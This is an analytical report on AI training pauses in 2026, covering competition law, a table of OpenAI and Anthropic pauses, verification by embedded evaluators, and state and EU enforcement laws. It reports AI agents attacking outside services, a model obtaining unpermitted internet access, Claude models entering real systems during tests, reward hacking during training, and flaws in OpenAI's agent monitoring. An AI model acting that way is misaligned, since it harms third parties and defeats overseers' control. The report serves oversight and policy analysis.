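Altman suggested that discussing perplexity could help fulfill the accord's promise to develop standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. But competitors that meet and agree to limit what they make risk breaking competition law.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to reduce output as illegal, whatever its benefits. They judge many other agreements, including most technical standards, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They would probably judge a shared method of measuring perplexity this way. A promise not to train past 0.70 is riskier, because it restricts the product itself.

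In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defence that a restraint on competition protects the public. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to dangerous buildings, and the court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended the pause by saying that racing was unsafe would be making much the same argument, though they could try to present a limit as a product standard that makes AI trustworthy enough to sell.

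EU law forbids agreements that limit production or technical development, but it allows a broader defence. Companies must show that the agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission accepted an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

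An AI pause resembles the first agreement in purpose, because it would keep a harmful product off the market, and the second in method, because competitors would agree not to use technology they could develop. Developers would have the strongest case in Europe if the limit were temporary and they kept competing on price, service and safety below the limit.

OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. If OpenAI agreed with a rival to stop competing and help it instead, a regulator might treat the deal as an illegal agreement to leave the market, or review it as a merger.

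Governments can reduce these risks in several ways, but Trump's signature on the accord probably does not. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or encouragement of a price-fixing scheme gave oil companies no immunity without authority from Congress. Developers have safer options:

- **Acting separately:** each company can decide for itself to pause, as long as it has not agreed to do so with the others.
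- **Lobbying together:** US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to impose a limit.
- **Asking first:** the Justice Department can say whether it intends to challenge a plan, although its answer does not stop private lawsuits.
- **Using the Defense Production Act:** companies have a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The president must first find a threat to national defence, and lawyers could dispute whether a law meant to secure supplies covers a promise to produce less.
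- **Changing the law:** Congress could exempt safety agreements or order a pause itself. Companies that merely obey an order have not made an agreement with each other, and EU competition law likewise does not apply where a law leaves them no choice.

An exemption also needs limits. It could cover safety thresholds while still forbidding developers to discuss prices, wages or customers, and it could expire unless Congress renewed it.

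### Whether joint promises protect the leaders

Competition regulators are suspicious of joint limits because companies often benefit from them at the public's expense. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fears about AI to win rules that would protect them from competitors. Safety requirements can have this effect even when nobody intends it. An audit that costs $20 million is a fifth of the budget for a $100 million model but only 0.2 per cent of the budget for a $10 billion one.

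Unlike a fixed cost, a limit on capability affects the leaders first. If Larkfield's best model has a log-perplexity of 0.70 and a newcomer's is at 0.85, a limit of 0.70 stops Larkfield from extending its lead and lets the newcomer catch up but not overtake. Smaller companies could also be exempt from the expensive audits until their models approached the limit.

But Larkfield might also welcome the limit because it could save the billions it would have spent on its next model and keep charging customers for the current one. The carmakers had a similar incentive when they agreed not to improve their exhaust systems. Larkfield would then have little reason to reach the milestone that lifted the limit, and its customers would wait longer than safety required for better products.

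This is a good argument against letting the developers write the terms alone, but not against having a limit. A public body could set the threshold, decide when the companies had met the milestone, and hear from newcomers and customers before extending the limit. Altman and Brockman's essay gives governments no specific role, so the objection applies more to the limit it proposes than to one set by law.

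## The pauses of 2026 and what outsiders could check

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made at least ten pauses, delays and reversals in some of their own work without waiting for a common limit. Most of what the public knows about these actions comes from the companies' own posts, mainly OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Ten stops in ten months

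| Start | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | How long | When the public learned | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | RL on Claude Mythos Preview, which went back three days | The same run, from an earlier saved copy | Three days' work lost | 31 August | Changes to the training tasks |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to RL tasks and scoring | Possibly training itself; Anthropic has not said | About a month | 31 August | A rebuilt system and new checks on repaired tasks |
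| By 20 July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Not stated | Not stated | 20 July | Not stated; OpenAI wrote new tests |
| After the July incident | OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | Some research, under tighter controls | Two weeks | 18 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| After the July incident | OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and tests | Until 28 August | 18 August | New safety and security requirements |
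| July or August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; riskier RL tasks | Other RL | "Several weeks" for RL | 31 August | New monitoring, though some tasks were still on hold on 31 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and its release | Some Astra training and tests | Until about 1 September | 7 August | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Attacks by AI agents on OpenAI's own defences, as a test | 11 days | Late September | Repairs to the flaws those agents found |
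| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | Not known | 28 September, from the press | Not known |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | 30 November | Due to end in January if safety work is ready |

The US directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June is not in the table, because the government started that episode.

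Incidents led to several of these stops. OpenAI's summer pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI did not name the other four, according to Fortune (2026). Its September pause began after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests because Claude models had entered real computer systems during such tests.

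Only OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, its next major model, is known to have come from a rule the company had written beforehand. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The February and April entries are not strictly pauses. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company went back to a copy saved before the habit appeared, changed the tasks and continued training. By April, it was producing new RL tasks faster than it could check them. It barred changes for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, but it hasn't said that training stopped.

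OpenAI's first reported stop of the year concerned internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company had paused access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. The same day, OpenAI also shut down a computing service that its training relied on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The two-week RL pause followed, though OpenAI has not published its start and end dates. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

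OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, as The Tribune reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Amodei described Anthropic's November delay as a precaution. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that he may extend it if the work on safety and on preventing the theft of model weights isn't good enough by January. Anthropic also postponed some releases and delayed full internal use of one advanced model while it ran more tests. It will try a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. That would create a separate check on building the successor, a check that OpenAI's three stages of review lack.

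### How much rests on the companies' word

Eight of the ten entries rest almost entirely on what the companies have said. The other two are delayed releases, and customers could see that the models were not on sale. Even for Astra, they could not see whether OpenAI had also slowed development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration about the delay, which confirms only that OpenAI gave notice.

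OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have believed that its most capable models were still on hold.

Anthropic's statements in August were also easy to misread. On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused riskier RL tasks for several weeks and had since resumed most RL. If "several" means at least three, the pause had begun by 10 August, before the Axios report. Anthropic may have meant that it didn't need to stop as much as OpenAI had, but readers could not have guessed that it had stopped anything. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training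 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) treated the disclosure as news.

It is also unclear who inside the companies made these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, writes that employees decided how quickly to resume training after the July incident. It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for the decision because state attorneys general had secured commitments about this kind of decision.

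### What an evaluator would need to see

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and plans. To confirm a pause, the evaluator would need to know what the developer had promised to stop. Phrases such as "certain frontier training" let the developer decide later what they covered, so the evaluator needs a pre-pause list of runs.

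Suppose Larkfield announces a two-week pause in its largest RL run. It owns 100,000 chips, 60,000 of which were used for that run. Over 14 days, the chips provide 100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million chip-hours. Compute logs show how busy each chip was. The job schedule records which program ran on which chips and who ordered it. The evaluator uses this schedule to match 95 per cent of the chip-hours to customers' requests, permitted research or idle time.

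That leaves 1.68 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for 28 hours of the paused run on 60,000 chips. If the matched jobs were labeled correctly in the schedule, the evaluator can report that Larkfield hid at most 28 hours of the run on its own chips.

That last condition takes the most work to check. In RL, a model spends much of its computing time attempting tasks, which can look like answering customers on a usage log. Larkfield could also divide one large run into many jobs labelled as small experiments, or rent chips elsewhere. The evaluator would have to compare customer use with billing records, read the code behind a sample of jobs, look for newly saved copies of the paused model, and see invoices from cloud companies.

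Interviews could reveal what the records leave out, such as an engineer's instructions to rename a job. They are useful only if the evaluator chooses whom to interview and staff can answer without fear of being fired. Finally, the evaluator needs the right to publish the result, even if Larkfield dislikes it. Otherwise the public will hear only about the pauses that the evaluator confirmed.

Judging whether it is safe to restart a run is much harder than confirming that it has stopped, which is mostly a matter of checking records. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings in which researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as researchers move from single models to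 groups of agents. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly its models could behave.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do so too.

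Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said it would give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Access on those terms would probably let an evaluator do most of the work described in the Larkfield example.

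The companies soon tried to limit what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. This fear is reasonable, because a job schedule that proves a pause also shows competitors how a developer divides its computing power. But it also gives companies a reason to redact the evidence the public needs.

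Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has previously worked with control their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential material, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

### The agreements so far

Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the four evaluators named earlier, covering these subjects:

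| Evaluator | What it examines | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak with |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Not stated | Covers a single run in its first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about models in internal use only |
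| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Not settled in October | Not settled in October | Anthropic pays for the work |

METR's assignment comes closest to what an evaluator would need to confirm a pause. METR can sample saved copies of the model from the largest training run, which might show whether that run had stopped, but not whether OpenAI had moved the chips to another run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

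Apollo's publishing terms are less restrictive than they first appear. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are weakest on staff interviews. If an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly paused run had continued, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was in dispute.

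In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, including its promises to pause. The assignments are also short, so the evaluators may leave before the next pause. OpenAI calls these assignments a first phase and plans a longer study with Transluce in early 2027.

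Business ties also cast doubt on evaluators' independence. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. This suggests some independence, but an evaluator that a developer wants to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

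### What investigators found, and what hearings can add

METR and Redwood Research have seen more of OpenAI's safeguards than any other outsiders. After the July incident, a team from METR and another nonprofit had six days on site over three visits. The team had so much material to read that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

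METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to pilot an embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

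OpenAI's two-week pause in RL probably fell within those three weeks. The researchers were on site with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but their task was to assess the monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July. With a wider assignment and access to the job schedule, they might have been able to confirm the pause.

Employees are the other likely source, and some may now be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three staff members for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried that OpenAI would search their phones. OpenAI disputes his account and says it remains committed to working with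 outside assessors. Whichever account is right, the dismissals are likely to make staff more cautious in interviews.

Legislators can question people whom a developer would never choose for an interview. New York's city council can subpoena witnesses and take evidence under oath, and a parliamentary committee sitting in Sydney can also summon witnesses. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Australia has a direct interest because AI agents hacked one of its government websites, ITPro reports. Parliamentary privilege in Australia also protects witnesses from being sued there over their evidence, which could help former staff who have signed confidentiality agreements.

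But an Australian committee can't force an engineer in San Francisco to attend, and legislators anywhere can ask only about pauses they have heard of. Until 31 August, nothing public would have prompted them to ask what Anthropic had frozen in April.

### Self-restraint or repairs

People who think self-restraint works can point to sacrifices that OpenAI and Anthropic made although no law required them to. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security work had been very expensive and had delayed frontier research. It estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features.

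During the pauses, Anthropic also fixed faulty training tasks, and OpenAI closed several routes by which agents could have escaped. In OpenAI's tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, and a model might behave better in a test that resembles a publicised incident than in a new situation.

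Critics can reply that the pauses were brief, selective and often disclosed late. OpenAI's two training pauses of known length lasted 14 and 11 days, and some research continued during the first. Anthropic took about six months to disclose its February reversal.

The complaint that the pauses were too short is the weakest of these, because a pause only needs to last as long as the repairs. It is harder to know whether the repairs were enough. OpenAI restarted its large RL run on 28 August under new safety requirements, but 23 days later it had to stop training again after another model went beyond its permitted access. The new requirements had not made the research environment secure, though they may have prevented something worse.

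Companies have a good reason not to describe a security flaw before fixing it, since doing so helps attackers. But they can announce that training has stopped or restarted without describing the flaw, so security doesn't explain why OpenAI waited 22 days to say that its September pause was over.

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without a binding agreement that the other would do the same, even though a company in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier loses by stopping alone. But most of these pauses served the companies' own interests. OpenAI's agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, and continuing in that state would have endangered its models and exposed it to lawsuits. Pauses like this don't show that a company would give up profitable work because the public objected.

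The public also doesn't know how often staff asked for a pause and managers refused. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that 80 incidents at OpenAI showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Without knowing how the company responded to each one, outsiders can't tell whether six reported stops in a year reflect caution or an unusually large number of emergencies.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence for self-restraint, because the company says no incident prompted it and the delay holds back the next model itself. The delay is partly meant to protect model weights from theft, which also protects Anthropic's business. In January the company must decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining. If it gave Faculty or METR its criteria beforehand and let them publish whether it had met them, the public would not have to rely on Anthropic's word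 alone.

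## Laws and officials that can hold a developer to its word

If Anthropic starts pretraining in January before its safety work is ready, an outside evaluator can at most tell the public. Forcing the company to stop, or penalizing it for continuing, requires a legal claim. No American law requires a developer to promise a pause, but several can impose consequences on a company that breaks a promise it has published.

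### How a broken promise reaches a court

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, writes on its website in January that it will pause training on any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, until outside testers approve its safeguards. It repeats the promise in advertisements. In June one of its models becomes capable of giving that help, and Larkfield keeps training it. In July Larkfield deletes the promise without telling anyone, and in September a former employee reveals what happened.

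The most direct claim comes under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, uses a three-part test for deception, set out in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026):

- **A representation, omission or practice.** Larkfield's promise qualifies even though nobody forced the company to make it. The law firm Kelley Drye, in Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, points to many FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for moving Europeans' data to the United States.
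- **Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.** The FTC looks at the overall impression on an ordinary reader, so a loophole that only a contracts lawyer would notice may not save Larkfield. From June until the deletion in July, its website promised a pause that the company had already decided against. After July the FTC would have to argue that earlier readers should have been told of the change, which is harder.
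- **Material.** The statement must be likely to affect what the consumer does. A hospital might have chosen Larkfield for its caution, but a student who wanted help with an essay probably never thought about it. The advertisements help the FTC here, because companies rarely pay to advertise something they think customers ignore.

The FTC does not have to prove that Larkfield meant to deceive anyone. But if Larkfield had announced in May that it no longer planned to pause, the agency would have had little basis for a complaint, because a company may change its plans if it does so publicly.

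Under Section 5, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It instead obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and each later breach can bring a fine of more than $50,000. Larkfield would therefore probably not be fined for its first broken promise, but could be fined for a second if it breached the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

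Consumers can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, so it is enforced only if the FTC chooses to bring a case. State attorneys general have almost identical powers under their own consumer laws, as Kelley Drye notes, and they can often seek penalties for a first violation. California's claim that OpenAI made deceptive statements about safety is an example.

Securities law protects people who buy shares. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, investors must show that Larkfield knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to them, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If Larkfield repeated its promise in a report to shareholders in late June, the statement was misleading. Deleting the promise without comment would be safer for Larkfield, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the rule covers half-truths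 but not pure silence.

Proving a loss could be harder still. Investors might gain from a broken pause, since the next model would arrive sooner, and they would lose only if the leak led to lawsuits or drove customers away. A secret pause could be riskier for Larkfield under securities law than secret training, because a delayed model means delayed revenue. Misleading safety statements to investors can still be costly. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that, after fatal crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

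A contract claim needs an exchange, and people who read a developer's promise on its website give nothing in return for it. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if the promiser should have expected someone to rely on it, that person did rely on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The best claimant would be an engineer who turned down a better-paid job because Larkfield had promised to pause. Some critics of Anthropic say people chose jobs there for a similar reason.

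The engineer would have to explain why Larkfield could not change its policy. In a 2000 case about a job-security policy at Pacific Bell, California's Supreme Court held that an employer could end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time, provided it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits that staff had earned. Larkfield gave no notice, which would count against it. Even if the engineer won, the court would probably award lost salary and let the training continue.

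A signed contract would be stronger. A large customer could insist on a clause that makes Larkfield pay a fixed sum if it keeps training during a pause. But the customer could waive the clause in return for a discount, and the public would have no say.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have made developers' published safety frameworks legally binding. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,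 from a single incident of certain kinds.

If Larkfield's promise was in its framework, the company broke the law in June by training through the pause. It broke the law again if it didn't publish the shortened framework, with reasons, within 30 days of changing it. But Larkfield could have dropped the promise in May, published a justification and carried on legally. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 lets developers discard any commitment this way, and also lets them promise to do essentially nothing.

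The duty to comply also covers only the framework, so a developer can put its boldest promises in a different document. OpenAI could do this by writing a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the regulators. SB 53 does ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

California has no inspector to check compliance. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public can't obtain these documents under the state's records law. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

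SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, and two of the people OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported a watchdog's allegation that the GPT-5.3-Codex release discussed earlier had broken SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI considers its framework's wording ambiguous, so a court would first have to decide what the company had promised. Other developers that write their own rules could also make them hard to break by wording them vaguely.

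SB 53 also prevents California cities from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore can't regulate this risk the way Cambridge regulated Harvard's laboratories in 1977.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went much further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required annual audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But Hochul signed it on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. The final version of March 2026 removed the ban and the audits and cut the fines by 90%, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

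In its final form, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) largely copies SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly lists names, addresses and owners, and the act gives officials no safety grounds for refusing it, so the requirement does not amount to a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

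A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules on what developers must report or publish, a power that California lacks. The office could perhaps require developers to announce when a safety pause starts and ends, so the public would not have to wait 22 days to learn that training had resumed.

Illinois restored the audits that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditing rules in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin on 1 January 2028:

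1. A large developer hires an auditor with experience of frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, although the developer can make it read them on site and restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures, and assesses whether senior staff have enough authority to enforce the rules.
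4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor could discover the breach by comparing Larkfield's promise with its training records, but perhaps not until months after the run had finished. The auditor also checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer that follows a weak one would pass.

Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have run an audit. The rule on financial interests could exclude others. For example, a court might have to decide whether Accenture's business ties with Anthropic disqualify its subsidiary Faculty.

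### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that sell such models in the EU must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU also covers a wider set of harms than any of the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

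The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

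The act generally doesn't cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can't order Larkfield to stop training a model it has never offered in Europe. But if the Commission is already investigating a model, Larkfield can offer commitments to reduce the risk, such as a pause in further training, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Larkfield would have to volunteer the pause, probably to avoid stricter measures.

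| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500m revenue | The same, for models developed or used in New York | The same, for models developed or used in Illinois | Sellers of general-purpose models in the EU; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, and file a disclosure statement | The same as New York, and hire an annual auditor | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
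| Who checks | Attorney general, relying on reports and tips | Financial regulator's new office, attorney general | Independent auditor, state emergency agency, attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
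| Power to stop training | None | None | None | None before a model reaches the EU market, unless the company offers a binding pause |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | Yes, within the EU |

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully specified when a stopped system could start again.

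The state laws leave other remedies in place. An attorney general who thinks a $1 million fine is too small can also sue under general consumer law and ask a judge for an order, as California has done against OpenAI.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a hold over OpenAI that they lack over its competitors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charitable assets. In 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which would make it easier to raise money. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could both have gone to court to block the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on several conditions:

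- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company and can appoint and remove its directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
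- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though the chair can observe the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The committee can therefore stop a release without proving that OpenAI has broken a rule. Its power over training is less clear. The committee reviews both the development and release of OpenAI's models, and a pause in training could count as a safeguard, but the conditions explicitly mention only halting a release.

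There is no public sign that the committee has used this power. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not publicly attributed either decision to an order from the committee. An unused power can still influence managers who expect the committee to object. OpenAI would reassure outsiders more if it published the committee's decisions, including those that allow a release.

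These conditions are firmer than most company pledges because OpenAI accepted them in exchange for permission it needed, and the attorneys general who gave that permission could sue if OpenAI took away the committee's power. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so this is a form of democratic control, although people in the other 48 states and the rest of the world have no vote. Similar conditions would be difficult to get from Anthropic, which has never been a nonprofit and did not need this kind of permission.

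### What a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that someone weighing up an offence compares the gain with the expected punishment. On that view, a fine deters a company only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone detects the breach and proves it, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking its promise.

Suppose Larkfield has annual revenue of $20 billion, about the same as OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million.

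Suppose Larkfield would gain $200 million by training through a six-week pause. A single $1 million fine can't deter Larkfield even if detection is certain, but a $600 million fine can if the chance of detection is above one in three.

A court might treat each day of training as a separate violation, although the state laws do not say so. Over 42 days, the maximum fine would be $42 million in California. In New York and Illinois it would be $124 million each, with $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 41. If all three states sued and won the maximum, Larkfield would owe $290 million. Even then, the fines would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 69 per cent.

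The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose whistleblowers and journalists alone would have a 10 per cent chance of catching Larkfield, and an annual audit would raise that chance to 50 per cent.

| | 10% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Fine of $600 million | $60 million | $300 million |

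Only a large fine combined with an audit would outweigh the $200 million gain. Illinois will have audits and the EU has a large fine, but neither has both, although the European Commission can examine a model itself. A lawmaker could deter Larkfield by adding audits to the EU's rules or by raising Illinois's fine from $1 million to more than $400 million.

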